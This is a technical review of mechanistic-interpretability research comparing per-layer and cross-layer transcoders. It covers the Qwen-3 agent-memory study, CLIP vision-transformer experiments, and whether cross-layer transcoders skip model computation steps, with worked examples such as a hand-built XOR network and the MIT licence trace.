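Researchers haven't settled on one transcoder design. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU with a tanh penalty and no skip connection. The Qwen-3 transcoders from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* are per-layer and use ReLU. Neither they nor the CLT released with *Cross-Layer TopK* have a skip connection. Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU, with target L0 values from 10 to 150 depending on the dictionary. It includes every transcoder and CLT with and without a skip connection, so researchers can trace the same prompt with matched pairs.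 For one combination of width and L0, it also includes CLTs trained from other random seeds, which researchers could use for the missing comparison of full graphs across seeds.

### Output fidelity in the agent-memory study

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a difference in sparsity can complicate a conclusion. The study traced Qwen-3 models running mem0, a system that stores facts from past conversations. The model extracts facts (Write), decides whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored memory (Manage), and answers questions from what it has stored (Read). For each operation, the researchers found features that recurred across attribution graphs. They then set the top ten to zero and measured the change in the probability of the model's predicted token. Their "causal gap" is the difference between this change and the change from ablating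 random active features in the same layers.

The public transcoders they used came in a low-L0 version for the smallest and largest models and a standard version for the other two:

| Model | Transcoder | Write gap | Manage gap | Read gap | Same top token as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | Low L0 | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 | 98.7% |
| Qwen-3 4B | Standard | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 | 97.3% |
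| Qwen-3 8B | Standard | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 | 97.3% |
| Qwen-3 14B | Low L0 | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 | 98.7% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can route memories before they can reliably extract or use their content. But the transcoder also changes between 0.6B and 4B, where the Write and Read gaps appear. To check whether the transcoder caused the gaps, they compared the replacement model's next-token predictions with the original model's on 50 prompts per operation and model size. The last column shows how often the top predictions matched. They argue that the 98.7% agreement at 0.6B rules out transcoder quality as an explanation.

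The description of this check doesn't make clear whether the replacement model included error nodes. If it did, even a transcoder that explained nothing would pass. If Mao and colleagues left them out, the check rules out a transcoder so inaccurate that it changes the model's answers. The figures are far above the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues reported without error nodes, which could mean that error nodes were included, but the memory prompts may simply have been much easier.

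In both cases, the transcoders could still divide up the computation differently. The low-L0 version for the 0.6B model might represent Write with different features on different prompts, so that no ten features recur often enough to have a large combined effect. The study has evidence that such scattering matters, since the Write gap at 8B rose from 0.224 to 0.358 when the researchers ablated 100 features instead of ten. Checking that outputs match cannot reveal such differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes SAEs that scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions stayed close to their random starting values.

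Other results in the study support its conclusion better than the fidelity check does. The same low-L0 transcoder showed a clear Manage gap at 0.6B, so it could detect at least one memory operation. The low-L0 transcoder at 14B showed a substantial Write gap, so low L0 does not always hide one. Mao and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2 transcoders. At 1B, the gaps were 0.27 for Manage but only 0.06 for Write and 0.05 for Read, while at 4B all three were at least 0.29. Because the same order, with Manage appearing first, occurs in another model family, it is harder to explain by the Qwen transcoders alone.

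No Qwen model was traced with both the standard and low-L0 transcoders, so the effect of sparsity cannot be separated from that of model size. If the 0.6B model also showed no Write or Read gap with a standard transcoder, low L0 would no longer be a plausible cause of the missing gap. Tracing the 4B model with a low-L0 transcoder would test whether lowering L0 can make an existing gap disappear.

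## How per-layer and cross-layer transcoders change the graph

Ameisen and colleagues ran a matched comparison of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). They trained both designs on their 18-layer model, with 10 million features each, and drew graphs of the same prompts with both. The CLT graphs have shorter paths from prompt to output, largely because one early feature can replace a series of similar features at later layers. Whether the shorter paths are an improvement depends on whether the later features represented steps the model takes.

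### Features that several layers write

The idea behind CLTs comes from *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024). They point out that two consecutive layers work almost in parallel, since both read the residual stream and add to it. A model could therefore compute part of a feature in layer 5 and the rest in layer 6. They call this cross-layer superposition. A dictionary for either layer alone would capture only part of the feature.

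Another reason for using a cross-layer dictionary was to avoid duplicate features across layers. In one example, two features stay in the residual stream for five layers, and partway through, two MLPs combine them into a third. Separate SAEs for each layer need 13 features to describe this, while an ideal cross-layer dictionary needs three.

Transcoders have less duplication to remove, because they reconstruct only what the MLPs write. A feature that stays in the residual stream without being written again doesn't need a new transcoder feature at each layer. In the example, PLTs would need two features for the third concept, one for each MLP that writes it, while a CLT could use one. PLTs should rediscover a feature only where later MLPs keep writing it, although *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) argues for CLTs on the grounds that PLTs tend to rediscover the same feature at every layer.

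Some evidence that this is common comes from a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features can read from and write to many layers. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on an 18-layer model. Most features were strongest at one layer, but many wrote substantially to most or all of the others. This is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but also with a simpler process in which one layer produces a feature and later layers strengthen it. *fmxcoders* reports that in standard crosscoders, decoder vectors are spread evenly across layers, yet only one or two layers effectively drive each feature's activation. This finding does not apply directly to CLT features, which read from a single layer by design, but it suggests that widely spread decoder vectors are weak evidence that the model forms a feature across many layers.

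### Amplification chains

In an amplification chain, similar features at successive layers activate one another. Such chains may be necessary because the residual stream often grows from layer to layer, as Ameisen and colleagues observed in their 18-layer model. Normalization rescales the stream before each MLP reads it, so anything written early becomes a smaller part of the input. If a direction makes up 10% of the stream's length and the stream then grows tenfold, the direction's share falls to 1% unless later layers write it again.

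Suppose that layer 1 writes a direction to the residual stream with strength 1, and the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 each add half of the direction's current strength. Ignoring normalization, layer 2 adds 0.5 and layer 3 adds 0.75, for a total of 2.25. Per-layer transcoders represent this with three features. A later feature that reads the direction receives edges of 1, 0.5 and 0.75 from them, and the graph also has edges from each of the three features to the ones after it.

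A CLT can use a single feature at layer 1, with decoder vectors of length 1, 0.5 and 0.75 for the three layers. The later feature then receives one edge of weight 2.25. If the layer-1 feature gets all its input from one token, the average length of the paths from that token to the later feature, weighted by path strength, is 2.67 edges in the PLT graph and 2 in the CLT graph.

The CLT graph would look the same if layers 2 and 3 had computed their contributions directly from the token, without reading what layer 1 wrote. In that case, a PLT graph would have no edges between the three features. A CLT can therefore represent both amplification and cross-layer superposition compactly, but its graph doesn't show which one occurred.

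### Copenhagen and Denmark

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark", the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph contains a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. Ameisen and colleagues found that these collapsed into features at layer 1 in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph.

The shorter graph is easier to read, and a missing feature is less likely to interrupt it. If each of seven dictionaries had an independent 95% chance of containing the right Copenhagen feature, all seven features would be present only about 70% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues call the resulting gaps chain-breaking. A gap does not necessarily cut every path, because earlier Copenhagen features also have direct edges to later ones. But the missing feature's contribution goes into an error node, where tracing stops.

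In the PLT graph, but not the CLT graph, some Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through later layers. A layer-1 CLT feature cannot be reinforced this way, because its activation is fixed before any later-layer Denmark feature becomes active. Its decoder vectors can still write "Copenhagen" at all the later layers, so the MLP outputs may be nearly right. But the graph would attribute all of that writing to the prompt, even if some of it depended on Denmark features.

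Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT has a different causal structure from the model, and is unfaithful to it if the model really contains this mutual reinforcement. Lindsey and colleagues had given a similar warning when they proposed cross-layer dictionaries. The PLT graph does not prove that the reinforcement is real, since PLTs are also trained only to match MLP outputs. Suppressing Denmark in the middle layers of the original model could help to decide. The PLT graph predicts that the later Copenhagen signal would weaken, whereas a CLT graph with only layer-1 Copenhagen features predicts that it would not.

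The PLT graph also has the advantage that a reader can simplify it afterwards, while a reader who has only the CLT graph cannot recover the separate steps. Grouping the seven Copenhagen features into a supernode makes the PLT graph almost as compact as the CLT's, and if the Denmark features form another supernode, the edges between the two groups run in both directions. A CLT does the grouping during training. Grouping PLT features afterwards takes work, and Lindsey and colleagues expected it to be difficult because randomness in training makes the dictionaries for different layers differ.

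Merging layers also complicates interventions. In the amplification example, an experimenter might add the CLT feature's decoder vectors at all three layers while the original model runs. After the experimenter adds 1 at layer 1, the layer-2 MLP responds by adding 0.5, and the experimenter adds another 0.5. The layer-3 MLP then adds 1, and the experimenter adds 0.75, which brings the total to 3.75 instead of 2.25.

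To avoid this double counting, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance and hold them fixed up to a chosen layer. This prevents the MLPs in that range from responding to the change, so the experiment can test the graph's predictions only for later layers. For a feature that writes to every later layer, no single range both captures its whole effect and tests how the model responds.

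### Path length and the two scores

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the size of the difference with two pairs of graphs. The path lengths come from an analogy about capital cities, and the scores come from a prompt about patent examiners, "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone".

| Measure | Prompt | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Capital-city analogy | 2.3 | 3.7 |
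| Replacement score | Patent examiners | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | Patent examiners | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Path length here is the number of edges between a prompt token and the output, so the average path passes through 1.3 features in the CLT graph and 2.7 in the PLT graph. On the other prompt, the completeness scores are almost equal, but error nodes account for 39% of the influence in the CLT graph and 63% in the PLT graph.

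The path lengths can explain most of this gap, because a path counts towards the replacement score only if it avoids error nodes at every step. If completeness is $c$ at every node, and every path has $n$ edges, then

$$\text{replacement} = c^{\,n}.$$

The values in the table give $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the PLTs, close to the actual scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The match is partly luck, because real paths vary in length and the path lengths come from a different prompt. But the formula shows that length has a large effect. If the PLTs also had a completeness of 0.80, their predicted score would rise only to about 0.44.

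A CLT's higher replacement score is therefore weak evidence that it explains individual steps better. The score rises when a CLT merges redundant features, but it would also rise if the CLT skipped a step the model takes, as one did in the hand-built network mentioned earlier. Completeness is less sensitive to path length, and on this prompt it gives little reason to prefer either design.

The pattern also holds across a set of 260 pretraining prompts, where switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change in method that Ameisen and colleagues tried. But with the same number of features, the CLT has roughly five times as many parameters as the PLTs. When they matched training compute instead, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others.

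Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a joint replication by Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind that compared CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores, even with the same number of parameters, although PLTs were "not dramatically worse".

In the replication, researchers also tried to get the benefits of a CLT with less compute by adding skip connections to PLTs, which in effect give each feature decoder vectors at later layers. On GPT-2, these skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs but generally lower replacement scores. The researchers suspect that the skip connections also pass on errors from earlier layers. On Llama, skip connections seemed to help somewhat, but less than switching to a CLT. The replication does not establish why cross-layer connections help or what they correspond to in the model.

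Mechanistic faithfulness is a more direct test. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs and PLTs matched the direction of the original model's response to a perturbation about equally well. PLTs had the lower squared error one layer after the perturbation, but for the largest PLTs, the error grew slightly faster over later layers than it did for CLTs. This may be because CLT paths are shorter, with fewer steps where errors can enter. Neither design is clearly more faithful on this test, but it averages over many perturbations, so it could miss an unfaithful step on a particular prompt.

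### Similar outputs in vision transformers

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can have nearly indistinguishable outputs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) compared them on CLIP, which classifies an image by finding the class name whose text representation is most similar to the image's representation. CLIP's vision transformer divides the image into patches and treats each as a token. An additional summary token represents the whole image, and the classification depends on its final vector.

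The researchers replaced the outputs of all 12 MLPs with transcoder predictions, either for the summary token alone or for every token. Both designs used TopK with 128 active features. The table gives classification accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Original model | PLTs, summary token | CLT, summary token | PLTs, all tokens | CLT, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 53.9 | 51.1 |
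| COCO | 43.1 | 43.2 | 43.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 80.9 | 70.1 | 68.9 |

The CLT is more accurate by 0.4 percentage points or less when the summary token is replaced, while the PLTs are more accurate by 0.4 to 2.8 points when all tokens are replaced. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer either design.

The two designs differ much more in how they build their predictions than in accuracy. Chatzoudis and colleagues measured how much each layer's features contribute to the CLT's predictions, using a version of CLIP with smaller patches. For patch tokens, each layer's MLP output came mostly from features of the same layer, so the CLT behaved much like a set of PLTs. For the summary token, the contributions came from many earlier layers. The two designs had nearly identical accuracy on this token, even though PLTs cannot represent it in this way because their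 features write only to their own layer.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of output. In another experiment on COCO, the researchers removed the most important source layer's contribution to the CLT's prediction of the last MLP output. Accuracy fell only from 43.3% to 43.0%, but the divergence between the altered model's class probabilities and the original's rose from 0.010 to 0.162. Two transcoders that give the same accuracy could therefore give noticeably different probabilities.

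The study did not draw attribution graphs, and the near tie may not apply to language models. On the 18-layer model, the CLT's replacement model predicted the same next token as the original more often than the PLTs' did. But even a finer measure of output would not necessarily favour the transcoder with the better graph scores. In one of the GPT-2 experiments that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, researchers finetuned skip PLTs to match the model's next-token probabilities. The divergence from the original model fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, which means that slightly more of the influence in the graphs came from error nodes.

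## Whether cross-layer transcoders skip steps the model takes

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can shorten a path by merging several copies of one feature. It can also write the result of a later step directly from an early layer, leaving out the features in between. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows that CLTs can skip a step this way in a small hand-built network, and argues that the usual training losses encourage it. The evidence for language models is indirect, and Lange and colleagues call it preliminary.

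### A network with two known steps

The hand-built network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). An XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. In layer 0, four neurons detect the ways in which either XOR can be true:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

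One neuron in layer 1 combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, then $e$ and $g$ are both 1, so $i$ is 1. If only one XOR is true, the sum is 1 and $i$ is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

Lange and colleagues recorded the activations for all 16 possible inputs and trained a JumpReLU CLT on them, with 32 features per layer. Under enough sparsity pressure, the CLT reconstructed both MLP outputs perfectly without activating any features in layer 1. It used only eight features, all in layer 0, with about two active on an average input. Four of them correspond to the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and each writes the final answer as well as the intermediate values. The other four fire when one of the XORs is false and cancel the incorrect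 parts of what the first four write.

A graph from this CLT would show the inputs producing the answer in one step, but in the real network, layer 1 cannot compute the answer without layer 0's output.

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but they kept the step. Their layer-1 features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and fire only when the answer is true. A PLT needs some feature to be active in layer 1, because layer-0 features cannot write there, but that feature does not have to read the intermediate values. The original inputs are still in the residual stream at layer 1, so four features could have recognised the four true combinations directly, without increasing the number of features active at once. So although the PLTs got this circuit right, their loss did not guarantee that they would.

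### Testing the shortcut on other inputs

One reader of the work argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. We can see what such a test might find by writing a one-step version of the network by hand:

$$\begin{aligned} i' = {} & \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3) \\ & + \text{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3). \end{aligned}$$

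Each term fires for one of the four true combinations. This one-step formula agrees with the two-step network on all 16 training inputs and on every input whose values lie between −1 and 1. They can differ only outside that range. For example, with $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the two-step network outputs 1 and the one-step formula outputs 0.

New inputs can therefore fail to expose a skipped step unless they are far enough from the training data, but an intervention exposes it immediately. If $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, erasing $e$ before layer 1 reads it changes the two-step network's output from 1 to 0, while the one-step version still outputs 1. The trained CLT has eight features instead of these four terms, so it may behave differently on intermediate values, but it would fail to reproduce the effect of erasing $e$ for the same reason.

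Whether a cross-layer transcoder skips steps matters more for using a graph to predict what happens when a model's internal state changes than for only learning which inputs affected the answer.

### Why the training loss rewards the shortcut

Wide, shallow networks can often approximate deep ones, and a CLT is in effect a very wide network whose early features have access to every later layer. The shallow version usually needs many more features, but the sparsity penalty applies to the features active on a token, not to the number in the dictionary. If a step combines one of 50 US states with one of ten kinds of question, a shortcut might need 500 features, one for each combination, but only one would be active at a time. This suggests that wider CLTs can represent more shortcuts, although Lange and colleagues report no test of that.

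A shortcut also requires early features to write to later layers, which training barely penalizes. TopK does not penalize it at all, because a feature takes up one of the $k$ places whether it writes to one layer or to all of them.

ReLU and JumpReLU CLTs usually have a penalty that grows with the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature writes to $n$ layers with vectors of length 1, the joined length is

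$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{n}.$$

The penalty for nine equal decoder vectors is therefore 3, whereas it would be 9 if each vector were penalised separately. It would also be 9 for nine features that each write to one layer.

These figures assume a penalty proportional to length. The tanh penalty of Ameisen and colleagues levels off at 1, so the extra decoder vectors add even less to it. With $c = 4$ and an activation of 1, the penalty is $\tanh(4) \approx 0.999$ for a feature that writes to one layer and $\tanh(12) \approx 1.000$ for a feature that writes to nine. Nine separate features would have a total penalty of about 9.

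The same saving lets a CLT merge an amplification chain into one feature. The loss rewards both this merging and shortcuts that skip the model's steps, and the two can look identical in the trained dictionary. For example, a feature that persists in the model from layer 0 to layer 10 and a shortcut past layers 1 to 9 both appear as one early feature with many decoder vectors.

Language models also limit shortcuts in ways the hand-built network does not. They have far more than 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table may not fit in the dictionary. A CLT feature also reads and writes at a single token position, so it cannot skip to a result that depends on another word until attention has brought the necessary information to that position.

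### Which layers have the active features

To look for the shortcut in a language model, Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 Small, using 100 million tokens of web text. Each had 10,000 features per layer, with about 12 to 15 active per layer on average. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the late layers had especially few. In the PLTs, all layers had similar numbers of active features. They trained the PLTs jointly on a summed loss, like the CLT, so the imbalance probably comes from the cross-layer connections rather than from GPT-2's activations.

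Not all CLTs concentrate their active features in the first layer. The CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base in *Cross-Layer TopK* could distribute 360 active features freely over 36 layers, and the number per layer peaked at 14.4 in layer 16. A JumpReLU CLT for the same model peaked in the same layer, at 28.5. In the joint replication that Lindsey and colleagues introduce, the number of active features generally rose with depth and then dropped sharply in the last few layers.

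The more consistent finding is that the last layers have few active features of their own. In the Qwen CLT, the final layer averaged 0.9 active features. Several late layers were not easy to reconstruct, since a version with ten active features in every layer still left around 25% of their variance unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* attributes the low counts partly to earlier features, which supply some of the late layers' output. It also reports more active features in the early layers than the difficulty of reconstructing them would suggest, such as 13.8 in layer 3, and connects this to the lightly penalized decoder vectors that Lange and colleagues describe.

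The selection rule in that CLT may add to the effect because it ranks features partly by decoder length. At the same activation, a feature with nine equal decoder vectors scores three times as high as a feature with one such vector. Early features can write to more layers, so they have more opportunity to rank highly.

### Which layers the influence comes from

A second measurement used attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. Lange and colleagues compared a public CLT by Hanna and Piotrowski with Google's public Gemma Scope PLTs. The prompts were an equal mix of memorised texts, hand-written prompts and ordinary sentences from the internet. The description of the experiment gives 60 prompts, but the caption of the resulting figure gives 45. For each layer $n$, the researchers calculated the share of positive edge weight that comes from features in layers 0 to $n$:

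$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n} \sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell} \sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e},$$

where $E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges from features in layer $\ell$, and $w_e$ is the weight of an edge. With the PLTs, this share grew roughly in proportion to depth. With the CLT, nearly all of the weight came from layers 0 and 1.

Some of this difference would appear even if the CLT never skipped a step, because a CLT edge includes everything the source feature writes at later layers. In the amplification example from the previous section, layer 1 supplied 44% of the weight reaching the later feature in the PLT graph and 100% in the CLT graph, although both graphs described the same process. Correct merging and skipped steps both move influence towards early layers, so researchers can't distinguish them by this measurement or by the count of active features, and need to examine particular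 circuits.

### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The MIT licence is a short, widely copied software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Lange and colleagues traced this prediction with the same two public dictionaries and reached opposite conclusions.

The PLT graph has two important groups of features in late layers. One promotes "sell" and related words such as "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other fires on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, including "edit", "build" and "bake". Together they raise the probability of "sell" to nearly 100%. The present-tense group receives input directly from the verbs in the list and from features for software and legal text. The "sell" group receives input from features for the "and/or" construction and from others for the context of a software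 licence. It also has direct edges from some tokens specific to the MIT licence, which may reflect memorisation. Lange and colleagues interpret this as the model mostly using general grammar, with memorisation adding a small correction.

The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another that fires on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But both are connected mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify a single token or fire on nearly everything. Judging by this graph, the model looks up the answer from the words of the licence, with little use of general grammar. The researchers searched the CLT graph for a counterpart to the present-tense group and found none.

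They then tested whether the present-tense features were real. A language model wrote 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features fired at the expected positions in only 11 of the 20 lists but in none of the controls, so they are quite specific. When the researchers steered two of these features, in layers 22 and 25, with a modest negative strength (−0.7×), the model continued the MIT licence with "selling" instead of "sell".

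Finally, they made up a licence with a similar list of verbs. The same features were active, and the same steering moved the model's predictions from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

These results are good evidence that late layers of the model contain a direction for verb form. On the MIT licence, steering changed the form of the verb without changing the verb itself, as we would expect if one group of features supplies the verb and another its form. The results on the invented licence also show that the direction is not part of a stored copy of the MIT text. Lange and colleagues argue that a CLT could reasonably merge these features into a feature for the MIT licence only if they fired on no other text.

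The steering tests provide weaker evidence about the earlier part of the path. The model could look up "sell" from the words of the licence and activate the present-tense features as a result, or it could use the more general route through "and/or" and software licences. Steering the late features would change the output in both cases. The tests are therefore evidence for the nodes that the CLT lacks, but not for the whole PLT account of how the model reaches them.

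### Other explanations for the two graphs

One reader replied that this CLT might simply have missed a feature. Lange and colleagues answered that the loss makes such gaps systematic in the middle layers, and said they were working on more cases. One example isn't enough to tell whether the gap is systematic or accidental. A better test would take many PLT features that steer the model successfully and count how many have counterparts in the CLT, and how many have counterparts in a second set of PLTs trained from another seed. The second count is needed as a baseline because transcoders of the same design already differ in many of their features.

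The two public dictionaries differ in width as well as architecture. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring features and attribution graphs, lists the CLT's width as about 98,000, while Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* has a width of about 16,000. Wider dictionaries tend to have narrower features, and a feature for the commas in one licence is very narrow, so some of the CLT's apparent reliance on memorisation could come from its width. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied another public CLT for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features per layer. Tracing the licence with that CLT would remove most of the difference in width, although it uses ReLU and the Gemma Scope transcoders use JumpReLU.

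Using the MIT licence as the text may also put the CLT at a disadvantage, because the licence is a memorised sequence. In a reply to readers, Lange and colleagues mention an unexplained finding that CLTs fail on such sequences, which they had expected to be the easiest.

The CLT could be right. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use a shallow lookup, and that the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the PLTs. An earlier Transformer Circuits Thread example, with a transcoder learning the absolute value function, showed that single-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. When two dictionaries disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

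The researchers also found CLT features harder to steer with than they had expected. They had hoped steering would be easier, since a CLT represents a concept once instead of repeating it at every layer. The difficulty fits the idea that CLT features do not follow the model's steps, but it could also come from the double counting described in the previous section.

### Cutting the connection between layers

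Lange and colleagues propose an intervention that could decide individual cases. The experimenter removes the earlier layer's contribution from the later MLP's input but leaves it in the residual stream. The later MLP's output should change if it uses the earlier layer's result for a new step, and stay the same if the two layers compute the same feature in parallel. In the hand-built network, cutting this connection means the network no longer gives the right answer, so layer 1 performs a separate step.

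Ordinary amplification can look like a new feature in this test. In the amplification example, layers 2 and 3 strengthen what layer 1 wrote. If neither can read it, the total falls from 2.25 to 1, even though neither layer adds a new feature. The test therefore needs to be combined with another check that Lange and colleagues suggest, comparing the directions that the earlier and later layers write. If these are nearly perpendicular, the later layer is producing something new.

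| Relationship between the layers | Effect of the cut | Directions written | What one early CLT feature would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compute the same feature side by side | Little or none | Similar | Nothing |
| The later layer amplifies the earlier one | Later contribution shrinks | Similar | The later layer's dependence on the earlier one |
| The later layer computes a new feature from the earlier one | New feature weakens or disappears | Different | A step |

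For the MIT licence, an experimenter could remove the directions for "and/or" and for software licences from the inputs to the later MLPs. This should reduce support for forms of "sell" if the PLT account is right, but hardly change it if the model looks the word up directly from the tokens. Because these directions come from the PLTs, a lack of effect might only mean that the PLTs found the wrong directions for a step that does exist. Using groups of neurons instead would make the test independent of both dictionaries.

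An experiment of this kind would be more informative than another general comparison of CLTs and PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues found neither clearly more faithful when they averaged over many perturbations. This is some evidence that CLTs don't skip steps very often, but it can't show whether a CLT skips steps on a particular path.

### Cross-layer writing and neuron alignment

Model neurons offer another way to check CLT features. A neuron writes only to the output of its own layer, so Shabalin and Piotrowski asked whether CLT features that resemble neurons do the same. They used two public CLTs, a JumpReLU one for Llama 3.2 1B with 32,768 features per layer and the ReLU one for Gemma 2 2B mentioned above. For each feature that reads at layer $\ell$, they calculated what share of its squared decoder length goes to later layers:

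$$R = \frac{\sum_{\ell' > \ell} \lVert \mathbf{d}^{\ell'} \rVert^2}{\sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} \lVert \mathbf{d}^{\ell'} \rVert^2}.$$

A feature that writes only to its own layer has a ratio of 0. A feature with nine equal decoder vectors, including one for its own layer, has a ratio of 8/9, or about 0.89.

This ratio correlated negatively with the cosine similarity between the feature's encoder vector and that of the closest neuron. The correlation ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 across the eight layers plotted, four per model. Features without a close neuron generally had ratios above 0.8. In late layers, a separate group of features whose encoders closely matched a neuron's had ratios of around 0.5.

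Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections do not follow the original model's computation. They also base this on their result from per-layer transcoders, where features without a matching neuron contributed almost nothing to the match with the MLP's Jacobian. But they did not measure that match for cross-layer transcoders.

We would expect a negative correlation even in a perfectly faithful CLT. If neurons in several layers jointly compute a feature, the CLT feature that represents it should write to all those layers and need not resemble any single neuron. The correlation therefore shows that CLTs contain two different kinds of feature, but it does not show that the features with many decoder vectors skip steps.

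Even the neuron-like features put about half of their squared decoder length into later layers, where the matching neuron cannot write directly. That half must describe something later MLPs do when the neuron is active, which could be amplification or further computation. A graph would attribute all of it to the early feature.

### Changing the loss or the reach of features

Lange and colleagues had not systematically tested any remedies. They thought the most promising was to train with a penalty on the sum of the decoder vectors' separate lengths, rather than on the length of the joined vector. Nine decoder vectors of length 1 would then have a penalty of 9 instead of 3.

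Hansen tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3 and reported little difference in how unevenly active features were spread across layers. The change also produced a wider range of decoder lengths and activation strengths, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. Hansen suggested that adding a term that directly penalises decoder length might help.

The tanh may explain the result. With $c = 4$ and an activation of 1, replacing the joined length with the summed length changes the penalty on nine decoder vectors from $\tanh(12)$ to $\tanh(36)$, and both are almost exactly 1. A strongly active feature still pays about as much for nine layers as for one. Making it pay for each layer would require a separate tanh for each decoder vector:

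$$\lambda \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} \tanh\left(c\,\lVert \mathbf{d}^{\ell'} \rVert\, a\right).$$

In the example, this would give a penalty of about $9\lambda$. It would also remove much of the reason for using a CLT, because one feature that correctly merges nine copies would receive the same penalty as the nine copies.

Penalising an uneven distribution of active features across layers has a different drawback. Some layers may really do little on a given token, and the penalty could make the CLT activate features there that don't match any computation in the model.

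Another option is to limit how many layers a feature can write to. In a model with 80 layers, an ordinary CLT needs 3,240 sets of decoder vectors, one for each pair of source and target layers, counting a layer paired with itself. If features could write to only five layers, it would need about 400. This would prevent long jumps and greatly reduce the computation needed for training. But a feature could still skip a step within its five layers, and long amplification chains would again need several features. Lindsey and colleagues also list restricting the range as an open question, mainly as a way to save computation.

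The replication tested incremental CLTs, in which each feature has an encoder at every layer and its activation accumulates with depth. Later layers can therefore change how active a feature is, which an ordinary CLT doesn't allow. Incremental CLTs performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters. With a skip connection, they also performed about as well as ordinary CLTs. These comparisons measured reconstruction and graph scores, so they do not show whether the design preserves intermediate steps.

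The loss could also reward features for following the model's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried something similar on a per-layer transcoder for Gemma 3 4B. They initialized the features at neuron directions and added a loss term that kept each feature close to a combination of four neurons. As a result, 67% of features had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.6 with a neuron. The transcoder's alignment with the MLP's Jacobian was 0.232, slightly higher than with ordinary training and slightly lower than with neuron initialization alone. Making features more like neurons therefore did little to make this transcoder respond as the MLP does, though the effect on a CLT could be different.

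## Training data that does not match the traced prompt

A transcoder learns from the text its trainers run through the model, but researchers can trace any prompt. If a prompt contains patterns that were rare in the training text, the transcoder may have no suitable feature for them.

Whether a pattern gets its own feature depends on how much that feature would reduce the average loss. Suppose an MLP writes a vector of length $s$ whenever a pattern appears, which happens on a fraction $q$ of training tokens. With a penalty of about $\lambda$ per active feature, a feature for this pattern lowers the average loss by about

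$$q\,(s^2 - \lambda).$$

With $s = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the saving is 0.0036 for a pattern on one token in a thousand and 0.0000036 for a pattern on one token in a million. A dictionary of limited width will therefore usually use its features for the common pattern. If someone then traces a prompt containing the rare one, that token can have the full squared error of 4 even if the average loss is low.

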